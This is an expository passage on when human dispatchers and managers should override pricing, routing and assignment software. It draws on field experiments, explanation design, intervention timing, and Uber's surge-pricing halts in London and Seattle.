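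How much a human override adds depends on the quality of the automated decision it is compared with. In a Columbia Business School article, Phillips says that negotiators can add a lot when a firm's list prices are poor, but much less when the firm uses data to set them well. *What Car Loans Can Teach Us About AI*, from the Smith School of Business, draws a similar conclusion from Canadian car loans, provided the company has rich data on its customers. A dispatcher who improves on a crude surge formula might not improve on a good one, so a firm should repeat the comparison whenever it replaces its software.

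Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, ran an experiment at an American metals retailer where salespeople set a price for each order. They built a statistical model of each salesperson's pricing from her past prices. For eight working days, the company randomly chose which of more than 2,000 price quotes would come with a recommendation from the salesperson's own model. She could accept it, adjust her price towards it or ignore it. Profit was 11% higher on the quotes with a recommendation, an increase of about $11 per item.

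The model had less information than the salesperson, who had spoken to the customer, but it was more consistent. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer argue that people price the same order differently at different times for bad reasons, such as making up for losses earlier in the day. A dispatcher could be similarly inconsistent after a bad hour, and a reminder of what she normally does might help.

The company in this experiment thought it too risky to test salespeople's overrides against leaving the model in charge, so the researchers simulated the comparison. They estimated that profit would have been 4.9% higher than under the salespeople if the model had set every price, and 7.8% higher if a second program had sent each quote to either the model or a salesperson, depending on which was likely to do better. The second program sent salespeople the complicated quotes, which had many items or special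 processing.

*The Power of Disagreement* (2025), as summarised in the *Management Science* overview, reports similar evidence from a field experiment on loan approval. People and an algorithm assessing applications together did better than either did alone. The gain was greatest when people overrode the algorithm after noticing inconsistencies in its recommendations. An inconsistency is a more specific reason to override than disliking the answer. A dispatcher might notice, for example, that the software lists the same crossing as 5 minutes for one driver and 15 for another.

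### Who benefits from a better price

Most of these studies count an override as an improvement if the seller earns more. At Zalando, customers bought far more clothes when managers could cut prices, and they presumably liked the discounts. A company that wanted to sell as much as possible would have judged the same overrides a success.

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, show how completely buyers' and sellers' interests can conflict. In their laboratory experiment, 300 participants played firms, two to a market. In every round, each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm if its price was no more than 4. The firms had no costs. Together they earned most when both charged 4, but either could take all the customers for a round by charging 3 instead.

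Some participants could use an algorithm that had learned to keep prices high. It charged 4 if both firms had charged 4 in the previous round. If the rival undercut it, it charged 1 until both firms had charged 1, then returned to 4. One group could use the algorithm only if they let it set every price for a whole game of many rounds, while another could override any price it recommended. The participants played five games, and the table gives the average price customers paid in the first and last.

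| What participants could do | Share of decisions to adopt | Price, first game | Price, last game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set all prices themselves | No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Hand pricing to the algorithm | 53% | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Adopt the algorithm and override it | 82% | 2.09 | 2.22 |

The right to override made people much more willing to use the algorithm, as Dietvorst and colleagues found for forecasts, but it did not keep prices high. Participants undercut the algorithm's price, which triggered its punishment, and they often failed to return to a price of 4 afterwards. Participants without an algorithm gradually learned to charge more.

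By the last game, customers in the override group were paying a total of about 133 units a round, compared with 187 where nobody had an algorithm. Sellers lost the same amount that customers saved. A manager judging the overrides by profit would call them a failure, but a competition authority would welcome them because they broke up a pricing arrangement that the algorithm was meant to maintain.

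In ride-hailing, drivers are a third group with a stake in the fare. If a dispatcher trims a surcharge to match a rival app, passengers pay less, but drivers may earn less, or may stay at home and leave passengers waiting. Binns and colleagues found that Uber's fares and drivers' fees vary independently, so the fare alone doesn't show who paid for a reduction.

*Auto Dealer Loan Intermediation* (Grunewald, Lanning and colleagues, 2020) finds that lenders' contracts give car dealers an incentive to raise interest rates on loans, and that many buyers react less to finance charges than to the price of the car. Some of the extra profit from a dealer's skilful negotiation may therefore come from buyers who don't notice what the loan costs.

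To protect customers from possible discrimination, several banks took this discretion away from dealers and paid them a fixed percentage of the loan instead. Jiang, Wei and colleagues, in *Designing Dealer Compensation in the Auto Loan Market*, report that interest rates then fell for customers with low credit scores and rose for those with high ones. Phillips and colleagues had found nearly the opposite pattern at the lender they studied, where dealers used their discretion to raise rates for the safest borrowers and, on average, lower them for the riskiest. Whether discretion helps poorer customers seems to depend on the lender and on how it pays the people who have it.

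### Drivers who leave the planned route

Research on routes has mostly looked at drivers, not dispatchers. Drivers who take a different route also replace the software's plan with their own, and they can see the road. If people's changes to routes usually helped, drivers' changes should be among the most helpful.

*Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery* (Li and Phillips, 2018) used a year of data from a large soft-drinks company in Mexico and the United States. Three-quarters of the deliveries did not follow the planned order. Drivers with more customers to visit were more likely to depart from the plan and to lengthen the route by doing so. Customers' postcodes also helped to predict where drivers would depart from the plan. The planned routes may have been wrong about certain neighbourhoods, or drivers may have had habits there.

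A much larger study covers 1.4 million parcel deliveries in Shanghai over six months. In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) trained a model to predict travel times, calculated the quickest order for the remaining stops, and compared it with the order couriers chose. The couriers' routes were predicted to take 54% longer at the median, and 91% longer on average because a few were extremely long. The gap was larger for inexperienced couriers and on routes with many stops.

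Couriers tended to go to the nearest stop, especially in heavy traffic or with many parcels left, which can make the whole route slower. Suppose a courier is on a long street with one stop 3 minutes to the west and two to the east, at 2 and 8 minutes. If he always goes to the nearest remaining stop, he drives 2 minutes east, 5 minutes back west, and then 11 minutes east, for a total of 18 minutes. If he starts with the western stop, he drives 3 + 5 + 6 = 14 minutes. The faster route begins with a longer drive, so it looks worse when he chooses his first stop.

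These figures don't show that couriers rejected good advice, because Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul calculated the best routes themselves. They do not know what navigation tools the couriers had, so a courier may never have seen a better order of stops. Their calculation also minimises only travel time, but a courier might reasonably take a slower route to reach an office before it closes or to avoid a school at the start of the day.

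Another problem is that actual travel took 51% longer than predicted at the median. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul take this as a sign that couriers' knowledge of traffic was no better than the model's predictions. But it could mean that the predictions were too low, in which case the supposedly best routes would also have taken longer than predicted. The study is good evidence that people plan long sequences badly without help, but weaker evidence about what happens when someone changes one leg of a computed route for a specific reason.

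Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite research by Mao and others (2019) in which drivers who had more experience or knew the area better delivered faster. Some firms, including Amazon and DHL, now try to build drivers' knowledge into the routes.

### Why people reject a plan

Workers can override software to save effort, as well as because they have information it lacks. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun, Zhang and Van Mieghem (2021) studied warehouse workers whose software told them which size of box to use. According to Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul's summary, workers departed from the recommendation for two main reasons. Sometimes the software had not accounted for something and the items would not fit, so the worker had to choose another box. In other cases the recommended box would have worked, but the worker chose one that was easier to pack.

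Both happen in dispatch. A driver who turns down a job because his van is too tall for the car park is supplying information the software lacked. If he turns it down because the customer lives on the fifth floor, the plan would have worked, but it required more effort from him than the software had counted. The firm may see only the second refusal as a loss, yet the driver may be carrying his fortieth heavy parcel of the day. A better plan would account for that effort.

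Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied drivers on a large ride-hailing platform that had begun recommending where to wait for passengers. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it contradicted their own experience of that place and time, or when other drivers were doing something else. Both reasons are sensible; if several drivers turn back from a bridge, for example, it is probably closed. But if the platform is trying to spread cars across the city, its advice will often contradict what most drivers are doing. Liu and colleagues explain why drivers ignored the advice, but leave open whether they earned more by doing so.

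Job assignment has a rough parallel in hospitals. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul describe research by Ibanez and others (2018) on radiologists who could change the order in which a system gave them scans. The doctors brought forward quick cases and grouped similar ones, and became less productive. Experienced doctors changed the order more often but were more productive overall, so a high override rate was not a reliable sign of poor work.

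### How little is known about dispatchers

*Dynamics and Impacts of Human-Algorithm Consensus in Logistics Scheduling* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a field experiment much closer to a dispatcher's job. One of China's largest logistics firms assigned some routes to human operators working with an algorithm and others to operators working alone. The researchers described this design before analysing any results, so the paper does not show whether the operators' changes helped.

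Even if the routes planned with the algorithm turned out cheaper, that would not show whether the operators' overrides helped. The savings might come entirely from the algorithm, and the operators might have made its plans slightly worse. To measure the value of the overrides, the firm would need a third group of routes that the algorithm planned without operators. Firms are understandably reluctant to run part of a live network without human oversight.

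Among groups with published results, Zalando's category managers are perhaps the most similar to dispatchers. Like many dispatchers, they supervise decisions that take effect automatically and change a small share of them. But they usually reprice once a week and know their products well, while a dispatcher may have a minute to act on an unclear radio message. They also differ in what they know that the system doesn't. A fashion trend builds up over weeks and will eventually appear in the sales data. A bridge closure is a single fact that the map may lack, and a dispatcher can often confirm it with one phone call. A dispatcher's overrides could therefore be better than a manager's because the facts behind them are firmer, or worse because the dispatcher has so little time to think.

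The retail results are a poor guide to emergency services, where an override can do more good or more harm. An ambulance dispatcher hears the caller and may learn things that no form records. But a mistake does far more harm, and the crew she sends to one patient is not available for the next. A retailer can test overrides by blocking them at random for two weeks and accepting some lost profit. An ambulance service could not ethically ignore a dispatcher who says that the road is flooded, so it would have to use past calls or a simulator instead.

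### What profit and travel time leave out

An average over ordinary decisions is very weak evidence of how well a dispatcher prevents rare disasters, which is one of the main reasons for having one. *Believing in Analytics*, a study of markdown pricing by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions a textbook that unsupervised pricing algorithms listed at $23 million, and thousands of products that another system priced at a penny. A person who prevented one such mistake a year might save more than she lost through a hundred small misjudgements, but a two-week experiment would probably record only the misjudgements.

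Suppose that without a dispatcher the software would send a driver into serious danger once in every 10,000 assignments on average. If a firm blocks all overrides for 10,000 assignments, about five shifts in the earlier example, there is a 37% chance that nothing dangerous happens. The firm would then find that its dispatchers' overrides had been adding a few minutes a day, and it would have no record of the dangers they prevent. Measuring safety requires longer records that include near misses as well as accidents, and tests with hazards that the software can't detect.

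Fairness also has to be measured separately. Phillips and colleagues mention lawsuits accusing car lenders of letting dealers discriminate, but their model uses facts such as credit score and vehicle type, not the borrower's sex or ethnicity. An 11% rise in profit could occur whether dealers treat everyone alike or charge some groups more. A dispatcher who waives surcharges when she thinks customers deserve it may likewise be helping people stranded by a flood, or she may be favoring mainly the districts she knows.

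Software can disadvantage a group consistently and on a much larger scale than a dispatcher can, so removing her discretion would not by itself make the service fair. A firm has to compare results across districts, customers and drivers, both with and without overrides.

Some good overrides will look like losses if the firm measures only time. The *Management Science* overview describes how Lian and others (2025) helped San Francisco's school district choose new start times. Officials explored thousands of schedules close to the best one and chose among them by considering goals besides transport costs. The district saved $5 million a year, and the people affected were more satisfied.

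A dispatcher can use the same freedom on a small scale. With the bridge closed, the best plan for the three drivers takes 20 minutes in total and gives B a 10-minute pickup. Another plan takes 21 minutes but cuts B's pickup to 8 minutes and raises C's from 6 to 9. If B has already had two long, unpaid pickups that evening and C has had none, the dispatcher might well choose the second plan. A study of travel times would count that choice as making the service a minute slower.

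## Which explanations help a dispatcher decide when to override

The dispatcher who spared B a third long pickup needed to know how B's evening had gone and that the software counted only minutes. If the software had already been sharing out the long pickups, she might have corrected for the same thing twice. Before she changes a plan, she therefore has to work out whether she knows something relevant that the software has left out, and a good explanation helps her do that.

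### Averaging with the algorithm

People often skip this question and split the difference. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call the habit naive advice weighting. A person averages her own estimate with the algorithm's and gives her own the same weight, w, every time, whether or not she has private information:

final estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × algorithm's estimate

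Suppose a dispatcher with w = 0.5 is estimating a trip across the river. On a normal day the algorithm's estimate is 20 minutes, hers is 30, and the trip takes 20. Her final estimate is 25 minutes, which is 5 too high. On another day the bridge is closed and only she knows about it. The algorithm's estimate is still 20, hers is 40, and the trip takes 40. Her final estimate is 30 minutes, which is 10 too low.

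No fixed weight is right on both days. If she always follows the algorithm, she is off by 20 minutes when the bridge is closed, and if she always follows her own estimate, she is off by 10 minutes when it is open. Suppose the bridge is closed one day in ten. If she gives the two estimates equal weight, her average error is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 minutes. The algorithm alone would be off by only 2 minutes on average, so a firm could find that she makes the estimates worse even though she knew about every closure.

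She would do better to start from the algorithm's 20-minute estimate and adjust it only for information the algorithm lacks. She would then leave it unchanged on a normal day and add 20 minutes for the detour on the day of the closure, and both estimates would be right.

In their first experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed online participants an algorithm's demand predictions for 20 products and asked them to make their own. Participants followed the algorithm too closely when they had valuable private information and not closely enough when they had none. This bias increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

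### Listing what the software uses

In the second experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm uses, without showing how it combines them, reduced prediction error by 25%. In a third experiment, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. This reduced error by 34%. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the difference between them doesn't show exactly how much the extra guidance adds.

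These people were predicting product demand, so the gains in dispatch could be larger or smaller. But the remedy suits dispatch well, because a dispatcher who hears about a closure can check whether the list of inputs includes closures. The list has to be specific enough for her to do this. She can't tell whether "traffic data" covers the bridge, but from "road closures, last updated at 06:00" she can tell that the software has no data on a closure from this afternoon.

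A list of inputs also helps when the software already has her information. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and others on radiologists who used AI predictions. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they ignored the overlap between the two. Suppose a trip takes 20 minutes in dry weather and 28 in heavy rain, and the software has already raised its estimate to 28. A dispatcher who sees the rain could ignore the same kind of overlap and add another 8 minutes, for an estimate of 36. If she knew that the software uses the weather, she would not count the rain twice.

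Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists' mistakes can be corrected, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. Dividing trips this way would be hard in dispatch, because the software that sorted them would again miss the unreported closure. Dispatch firms therefore have more reason to try to correct dispatchers' mistakes.

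A real system may have hundreds of inputs, so its designers have to choose a few to show. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) develops a theory of algorithms that select a few facts about each case for a person to consider. It distinguishes sophisticated readers, who also consider the rule that selected the facts, from naive readers, who learn only from the facts themselves.

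Suppose a dispatch tool displays every road closure reported to it, and for B's trip it displays "5 minutes, dry road". A sophisticated dispatcher who has heard that the bridge is closed will realize that the tool has no report of the closure, while a naive one may assume the tool has confirmed that the bridge is open. The designers can help the naive dispatcher by printing the rule on the screen: "Any closure we know of appears here."

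### What Zara added to its screen

Firms often judge an explanation by whether people accept more of the software's recommendations. The Spanish fashion retailer Zara had good reason to want its managers to accept more of them. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, software that recommended price cuts for clearance sales raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. But when Zara introduced the software more widely, managers often ignored it.

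Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied seven sales campaigns at Zara, from the winter of 2010 to the winter of 2013. Each week the software recommended a price for every category of clothes and forecast the revenue. In the first campaign, managers accepted 61% of its prices in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in countries where franchises ran them.

Many managers still followed an old rule of cutting a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. The software was designed to maximise revenue, which sometimes means leaving clothes unsold. The software's screen, modelled on the old weekly reports, prominently displayed stock and speed of sales. Managers were more likely to reject a price when the stock would take longer to sell.

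Managers who changed a price could see the software recalculate its revenue forecast. Many overrode the software even though they could see roughly how much revenue the change would cost. Showing someone that cost may have little effect if she is pursuing a different goal.

Zara then changed the screen twice. In summer 2011 it added a revenue score, which compared clearance revenue with the full-price value of the initial stock. This had no significant effect on how often franchise managers accepted the recommendations. In summer 2012 it added the manager's own score for the same product group and week of the previous year. Acceptance in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points, probably because managers now had something to compare the current score with.

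Zara made each change for everyone at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca compared franchises with the countries where Zara owned the shops. Managers in those countries had helped to improve the screen and, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*, had begun to consider the revenue score before the screen showed it, so they were an imperfect comparison group.

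The effect was also uneven. Acceptance rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had accepted least before, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had accepted most. Some of this could be chance, since people with unusually low or high rates in one period tend to move closer to the average in the next.

People can accept more recommendations without getting better at judging them. Neither addition explained why the software chose a particular price, and the study doesn't show whether the remaining overrides were more justified than before. The revenue score improved overall between the first campaign and the last, but other things also changed in those three years. If a dispatch firm showed last week's average pickup time beside today's, dispatchers might well override less often, but they might also be discouraged from delaying a pickup to keep a driver away from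 a flood.

A hiring experiment summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* supports the same conclusion. Disclosing how the algorithm worked had surprisingly little effect on people's preferences, but telling managers how well they had hired raised their use of the algorithm from 34% to 50%. Learning about their own record may make people more willing to accept software without making them any better at spotting its mistakes.

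### Disagreeing at the right time

The loan experiment from the previous section is more informative because it looked at when people disagreed with the algorithm as well as how often. In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), human evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm's help. Some had limited information about the applicant and others had a lot, and within each group only some could see the algorithm's rationale.

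In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu explains that seeing the algorithm's rationale made evaluators' overrides more selective and more effective, though evaluators did not disagree with it much more often. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gains came from fairly few cases. Together, evaluators and the algorithm rejected fewer good applicants without significantly increasing risky approvals.

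The best overrides came when the algorithm's reasons seemed inconsistent, which Wang and colleagues call self-contradiction. People also disagreed with the algorithm because they generally made decisions differently, but this did not improve the results, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

A dispatch tool might display "quick crossing" as the reason for sending driver B over the bridge, while the same screen shows that the last two drivers took 20 minutes to cross. The dispatcher then has good reason to call one of those two drivers. She could miss the conflict if the screen showed only a green tick, or only the reason without the recent trips.

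Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, likewise report that loan evaluators at an Asian microloan company made better decisions when they had a lot of information as well as the machine's explanations. They also co-wrote the other loan study, so this is not independent confirmation. But it makes sense that people need other information to check an explanation against.

A contradiction can appear on the screen only if the system has received some of the correct information. If the police closed the bridge two minutes ago, the map, the recent trips and the stated reason may all still show it as open. Nothing on the screen will look wrong, so the dispatcher needs to know how old the information is.

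### NASA's tools for airline dispatchers

Airline dispatchers plan flights and follow them from the ground. According to NASA's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018), a set of slides for a dispatcher workshop, dispatchers usually get a flight plan from software and modify it with no feedback about why the software made its choices. NASA built a tool that recommends airports when bad weather, a system failure or a medical emergency forces an aircraft to divert. It presents them in a table that shows the reasoning and the weight of each factor. The dispatcher can change the weights and ask for ratings of other airports.

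Participants rated the table 8.33 out of 9 for how much they liked it and 7.67 for how much it helped them decide. They rated the weights 8.33 for both. One participant liked being able to see how their own decision differed from the computer's.

Adjustable weights would also have helped the dispatcher who wanted to spare B. With the bridge closed, the fastest plan takes 4 minutes for A, 10 for B and 6 for C. The fairer plan takes 4, 8 and 9. If she makes each of B's minutes count double, the fastest plan scores 4 + 20 + 6 = 30 and the fairer plan 4 + 16 + 9 = 29, so the software chooses the fairer one. By adjusting the weight, she can also find that the choice changes once a minute of B's time counts for more than one and a half minutes of anyone else's, and then consider whether she values B's time that much.

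In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested a ground station with and without such features. Participants worked through two 50-minute scenarios with about 40 aircraft. They preferred the version with the features for keeping up with important issues, and reported that it reduced their workload. Shively (2017), describing a similar study, mentions potential disadvantages as well as advantages.

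In a related experiment, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, had 12 pilots act as "super dispatchers" to study how the diversion tool's transparency affected their trust in it and their agreement with its advice. Lyons, Sadler and colleagues compared the existing screen with one that added a number for each airport's likely success and another that gave the rationale for the recommendation. Trust was highest when the screen gave the rationale.

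This is good evidence that people who do such work want to see reasons, but weaker evidence that the reasons help them catch mistakes, because someone can like a table or trust a tool and still accept its recommendation of the wrong airport. A test of oversight would include some wrong recommendations and count how often people rejected them and how often they rejected good ones.

### Explanations that make a wrong plan convincing

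Some explanations make people's decisions worse. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes an experiment in which Kunar, Montana and Watson found that making a computer aid more transparent worsened people's decisions in a visual search task. Such aids can help medical staff look for signs of cancer in breast scans.

A true reason can support a false conclusion. Suppose the tool's explanation for B's 5-minute trip is that traffic near the bridge is light. The road may be empty because the police have closed it. A dispatcher who was already wondering about the bridge might find the light traffic reassuring, when it should make her more suspicious.

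The usual measure of how far people follow advice can hide this damage. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which compares people's use of simple and opaque models, describes this measure, called the weight of advice, as how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the estimate she is given. A person who moves halfway has a weight of advice of 0.5, like the dispatcher in the example of naive advice weighting.

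Suppose a persuasive explanation raises her weight of advice to 0.8. On a normal day, her estimate moves from 30 to 22 minutes, and her error falls from 5 minutes to 2. When the bridge is closed, her estimate moves from 40 to 24 minutes, and her error rises from 10 minutes to 16. If the bridge is closed one day in ten, her average error falls from 5.5 minutes to 3.4. A firm that looked only at the average would call the explanation a success, even though it makes her estimates worse when she knows something the software doesn't.

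A firm should therefore measure ordinary cases separately from those where the dispatcher has information the software lacks. In ordinary cases, a good explanation should bring her decisions closer to the software's recommendations. When she knows about a closure that isn't in the software's data, the explanation should leave her free to depart from the recommendation, and ideally give her a reason to.

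### Five kinds of explanation

The three-driver batch from the first section shows what a dispatcher can learn from different explanations. The software sends A to job 2, B to job 1 and C to job 3, although A is closer to job 1. The details about data and past trips below are invented.

| Kind of explanation | Example | How it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs used | Travel times come from the road map and current traffic speeds | Shows whether the software already has the dispatcher's information | An input on the list may be wrong or out of date |
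| Main reason | No other driver can reach job 2 as quickly as A | Makes sense of a plan that looks odd | A sensible reason may depend on a wrong travel time |
| Best alternative and its cost | Sending A to job 1 adds 4 minutes in total | Shows what happens to the other jobs | The cost comes from the same travel times as the plan |
| Confidence | Nine in ten trips like B's took 4 to 7 minutes | Draws attention to doubtful estimates | Past trips reveal nothing about a new closure |
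| Known gaps | The map has no closures reported since 06:00 | Shows where the dispatcher's knowledge is likely to matter | Nobody can list every gap |

The lists of inputs and known gaps most directly help a dispatcher tell whether they know something the software doesn't. The experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues support listing inputs. The case for listing gaps rests mainly on logic, since a dispatcher would otherwise have to work out what is missing from the list of inputs. The list of gaps should be introduced as a list of examples, because it will omit any the designers never thought of, and a short list might wrongly suggest that everything else is covered.

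The best alternative matters once the dispatcher suspects a mistake. She can use what she knows about the detour to estimate what an override would gain, as in the first section, but she needs the software to calculate what it would lose if she is wrong, which here is 4 minutes. "Best alternative" should mean the best plan that includes the change she has in mind. For example, if she wants to send C to job 2, the best such plan takes 21 minutes, so the override would lose 5 minutes if she is wrong.

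The plan is 4 minutes faster than the alternative, so B's trip can take up to 9 minutes, 4 more than expected, before the alternative becomes better. That 9-minute limit is easier to use than the 4-minute difference, because a dispatcher who knows the detour takes 15 minutes can compare 15 with 9 without calculating a total.

Confidence is probably the easiest of the five to misread. A dispatcher who sees "95% confident" may take it as the chance that the plan is right, when it describes only the spread of past travel times. More precision may not help. In a randomised experiment with loan specialists, Hoong replaced a continuous AI risk score with coarser signals, using a cutoff set by theory. The specialists made better decisions with the coarser signals than with the full score or no AI. A dispatch tool could likewise mark each trip only as "usual" or "check", with the cutoff at the travel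 time that would change the plan. In this batch, a trip that often takes more than 9 minutes would get "check", while one that varies between 4 and 7 minutes would not.

A plain-language explanation that contains all five could read like this:

> A goes to job 2 (5 minutes), B to job 1 (5 minutes) and C to job 3 (6 minutes), a total of 16 minutes. A is closer to job 1 than B is, but no other driver can reach job 2 as quickly as A. The best plan that sends A to job 1 takes 20 minutes in total. It becomes the faster plan if B's trip to job 1, which crosses the river bridge, takes more than 9 minutes. These times come from the road map and traffic speeds at 14:05. Nine in ten recent trips like B's took between 4 and 7 minutes. Things we may not know about include road closures since 06:00, drivers' radio messages and how urgent each job is.

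This explanation gives a dispatcher who has heard that the bridge is closed the facts she needs to decide whether to override: B's trip crosses the bridge, the map may not show the closure, and the detour is long enough to change the plan. It also gives a dispatcher who merely dislikes sending B past A a reason to keep the plan. The same text could be a starting point for the explanation that a driver has a legal right to request.

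It takes about half a minute to read, though, and a shift with 2,000 assignments in eight hours has a new one every 14 seconds. The board could show only "Changes if B takes over 9 minutes; crosses bridge" and keep the rest a click away. The *Management Science* overview describes a banking app whose customers often ignored warnings that they were about to overdraw, and responded more to simpler ones. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites research by Snyder and others in which people relied on algorithms when they had to decide quickly. A dispatcher who has no time to read a long explanation may be left with a vague impression that the plan has good reasons behind it.

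### Explanations written by a language model

A firm could have a language model write these explanations and answer the dispatcher's questions. But language models can produce a clear reason for almost any plan, even if the software didn't choose the plan for that reason. An explanation is faithful if it describes what led the software to its decision, and a dispatcher can't judge that from how reasonable the explanation sounds.

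Suppose she asks why A isn't going to job 1, and the language model replies that A is too far away. That is plausible to anyone who hasn't seen the table of pickup times. One way to test it is to change the fact the explanation relies on and run the solver again. If A were 1 minute from job 1 instead of 4, the best plan that sent A there would take 1 + 10 + 6 = 17 minutes. The software would still choose its original 16-minute plan, so distance from job 1 is not the reason.

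The explanation that A is the best driver for job 2 does better on the same test. If B could reach job 2 in 5 minutes instead of 10, sending A to job 1, B to job 2 and C to job 3 would take 15 minutes, and the software would switch to that plan. A firm can automate such tests and can also reject any explanation that mentions a fact the solver never received. If the solver has only pickup times, for example, it can't have kept C away from job 1 because C's shift was about to end.

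It is safer to have the solver produce the facts and use the language model only to put them into words. The solver can supply the total, the best alternative and its total, and the 9-minute limit, and a separate check can confirm that each number in the text matches. For a standard message like the one above, a fixed template would work as well with less risk. A language model is more useful when the dispatcher asks something the template doesn't cover, such as what would happen if C took job 2 and B went home. It can rerun the solver with that change and report the result.

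The system could also misinterpret her question and run the wrong calculation. If it removes B from job 1 but leaves him available for job 3, the total will be correct for a question she didn't ask. The reply should therefore begin with the system's assumptions, such as "C to job 2, B unavailable", so she can catch the error before acting on the answer.

Fluent writing can also hide mistakes. In the loan experiment, people caught mistakes partly because they could see that the algorithm's reasons did not fit together. A language model asked for a clear summary might leave out the dispatcher's best clue, an awkward detail such as two recent crossings that took 20 minutes. The firm should require the text to include any recent trip that conflicts with the estimate, even if this makes the explanation less tidy. Mitchell and colleagues worry about summaries that win approval because they are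 easy to skim. Similarly, a firm that chose its explanations by how often dispatchers accepted the plan would favour the ones that hide such conflicts.

Even a faithful explanation can be wrong about the road. If the software wrongly estimates that B's trip takes 5 minutes, a faithful explanation will include that figure, and running the solver again will confirm that it affected the result. Only someone who knows about the bridge can correct the estimate, and she has to do so before B leaves.

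## How quickly a dispatcher can intervene

A dispatcher who knows that the bridge is closed still has to stop driver B in time. She must notice the problem, understand which jobs it affects, decide what to do and make the change. The change must then take effect, which here means that B sees it on his phone and turns round. The whole intervention takes

notice + understand + decide + act + take effect

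and it helps only if this total is shorter than the time before the decision becomes too costly to reverse.

Suppose another driver radios in about the closure just as B sets off. The dispatcher takes 20 seconds to hear the message, 15 to find B's trip on the board, 10 to decide to send A instead and 5 to make the change. The drivers take another 10 seconds to respond, so the total is one minute.

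With the bridge closed, the software's plan takes 26 minutes of total pickup time and the override takes 20, but only if nobody has left yet. After t minutes, A has driven t minutes towards job 2 and B has driven t minutes towards the bridge. If both must go back the way they came, each loses 2t minutes, so the override takes 20 + 4t minutes. After one minute it takes 24 and saves only 2. After 90 seconds it saves nothing, and after two minutes it makes the total worse.

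This is the worst case, since A's new route may share a road with his old one. But it means the tool should calculate the effect of an override from where the drivers are now. To save time, a firm should also look first at how the dispatcher learns of a road closure. A direct feed from the police could save most of the 20 seconds it takes her to hear about one, while a better button might save 3 of the 5 seconds it takes her to make the change.

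### How much time each decision allows

| Decision | When it becomes costly to reverse | What can still help afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fare quote | When the passenger accepts it or gives up | A refund, but only for people who paid |
| Job offer | When a driver accepts and sets off | Another driver, though the first loses work he had accepted |
| Driver under way | Gradually, as he drives the wrong way | A new plan from his current position |
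| Ambulance | As soon as it leaves, because other patients may need it | A second ambulance, which leaves another area with less cover |

A passenger may accept or reject a fare within seconds, so no dispatcher can check quotes one by one. She can instead set a limit beforehand, change prices for a whole area, or arrange refunds. Drivers have nearly as little time to respond to job offers. If an offer stays on a driver's phone for 15 seconds, the one-minute intervention above comes too late to stop him accepting it.

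According to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), published standards in the early 1990s gave staff three minutes to take a call, choose an ambulance and send it, and the ambulance had to arrive within 14 minutes of the call. A one-minute check would use a third of the three minutes, but it can still be worthwhile because an ambulance sent from the wrong place may lose far more than a minute on the road. The inquiry thought the risk of sending the wrong vehicle probably outweighed the time saved by letting call takers send ambulances without a specialist.

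### How long it took to stop surge pricing

On the night of 3 June 2017, attackers drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge and stabbed people nearby. Demand for cars rose and Uber's software raised fares. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, the attack began just after 10 p.m., the police posted a first warning on Twitter at 10:28, and ambulance officials told people to avoid the area at 10:37. Uber says it manually switched off surge pricing in the area around the attacks at 10:50. IBTimes UK's *'Lower than low'* reports that Uber had extended this to all of central London by 11:40, and that some users thought the halt had taken about two hours.

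By Uber's account, the first halt came nearly 50 minutes after the attack began and 22 minutes after the police warning. Uber took another 50 minutes to widen it. In *London Bridge Attack*, Elvidge (2017), Uber's general manager in London, said the firm acted as soon as it heard about the incident. If so, most of the first delay was the time Uber took to learn of the attack, and a faster off switch would have made little difference.

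Uber was also slow to turn off surge pricing in Seattle in January 2020, after a shooting downtown at about 5 p.m. It told the technology news site GeekWire that it did so at around 6 p.m. within roughly a mile of the shooting. The local television station KING 5 reported that Uber and Lyft fares had reached as much as five times the normal rate, and that there was still a "significant lag" in manual overrides despite the firms' efforts to speed them up. A customer showed another station, KIRO 7, that prices were back to normal after 6:30. The change may have taken half an hour to reach customers, or this customer may not have checked earlier.

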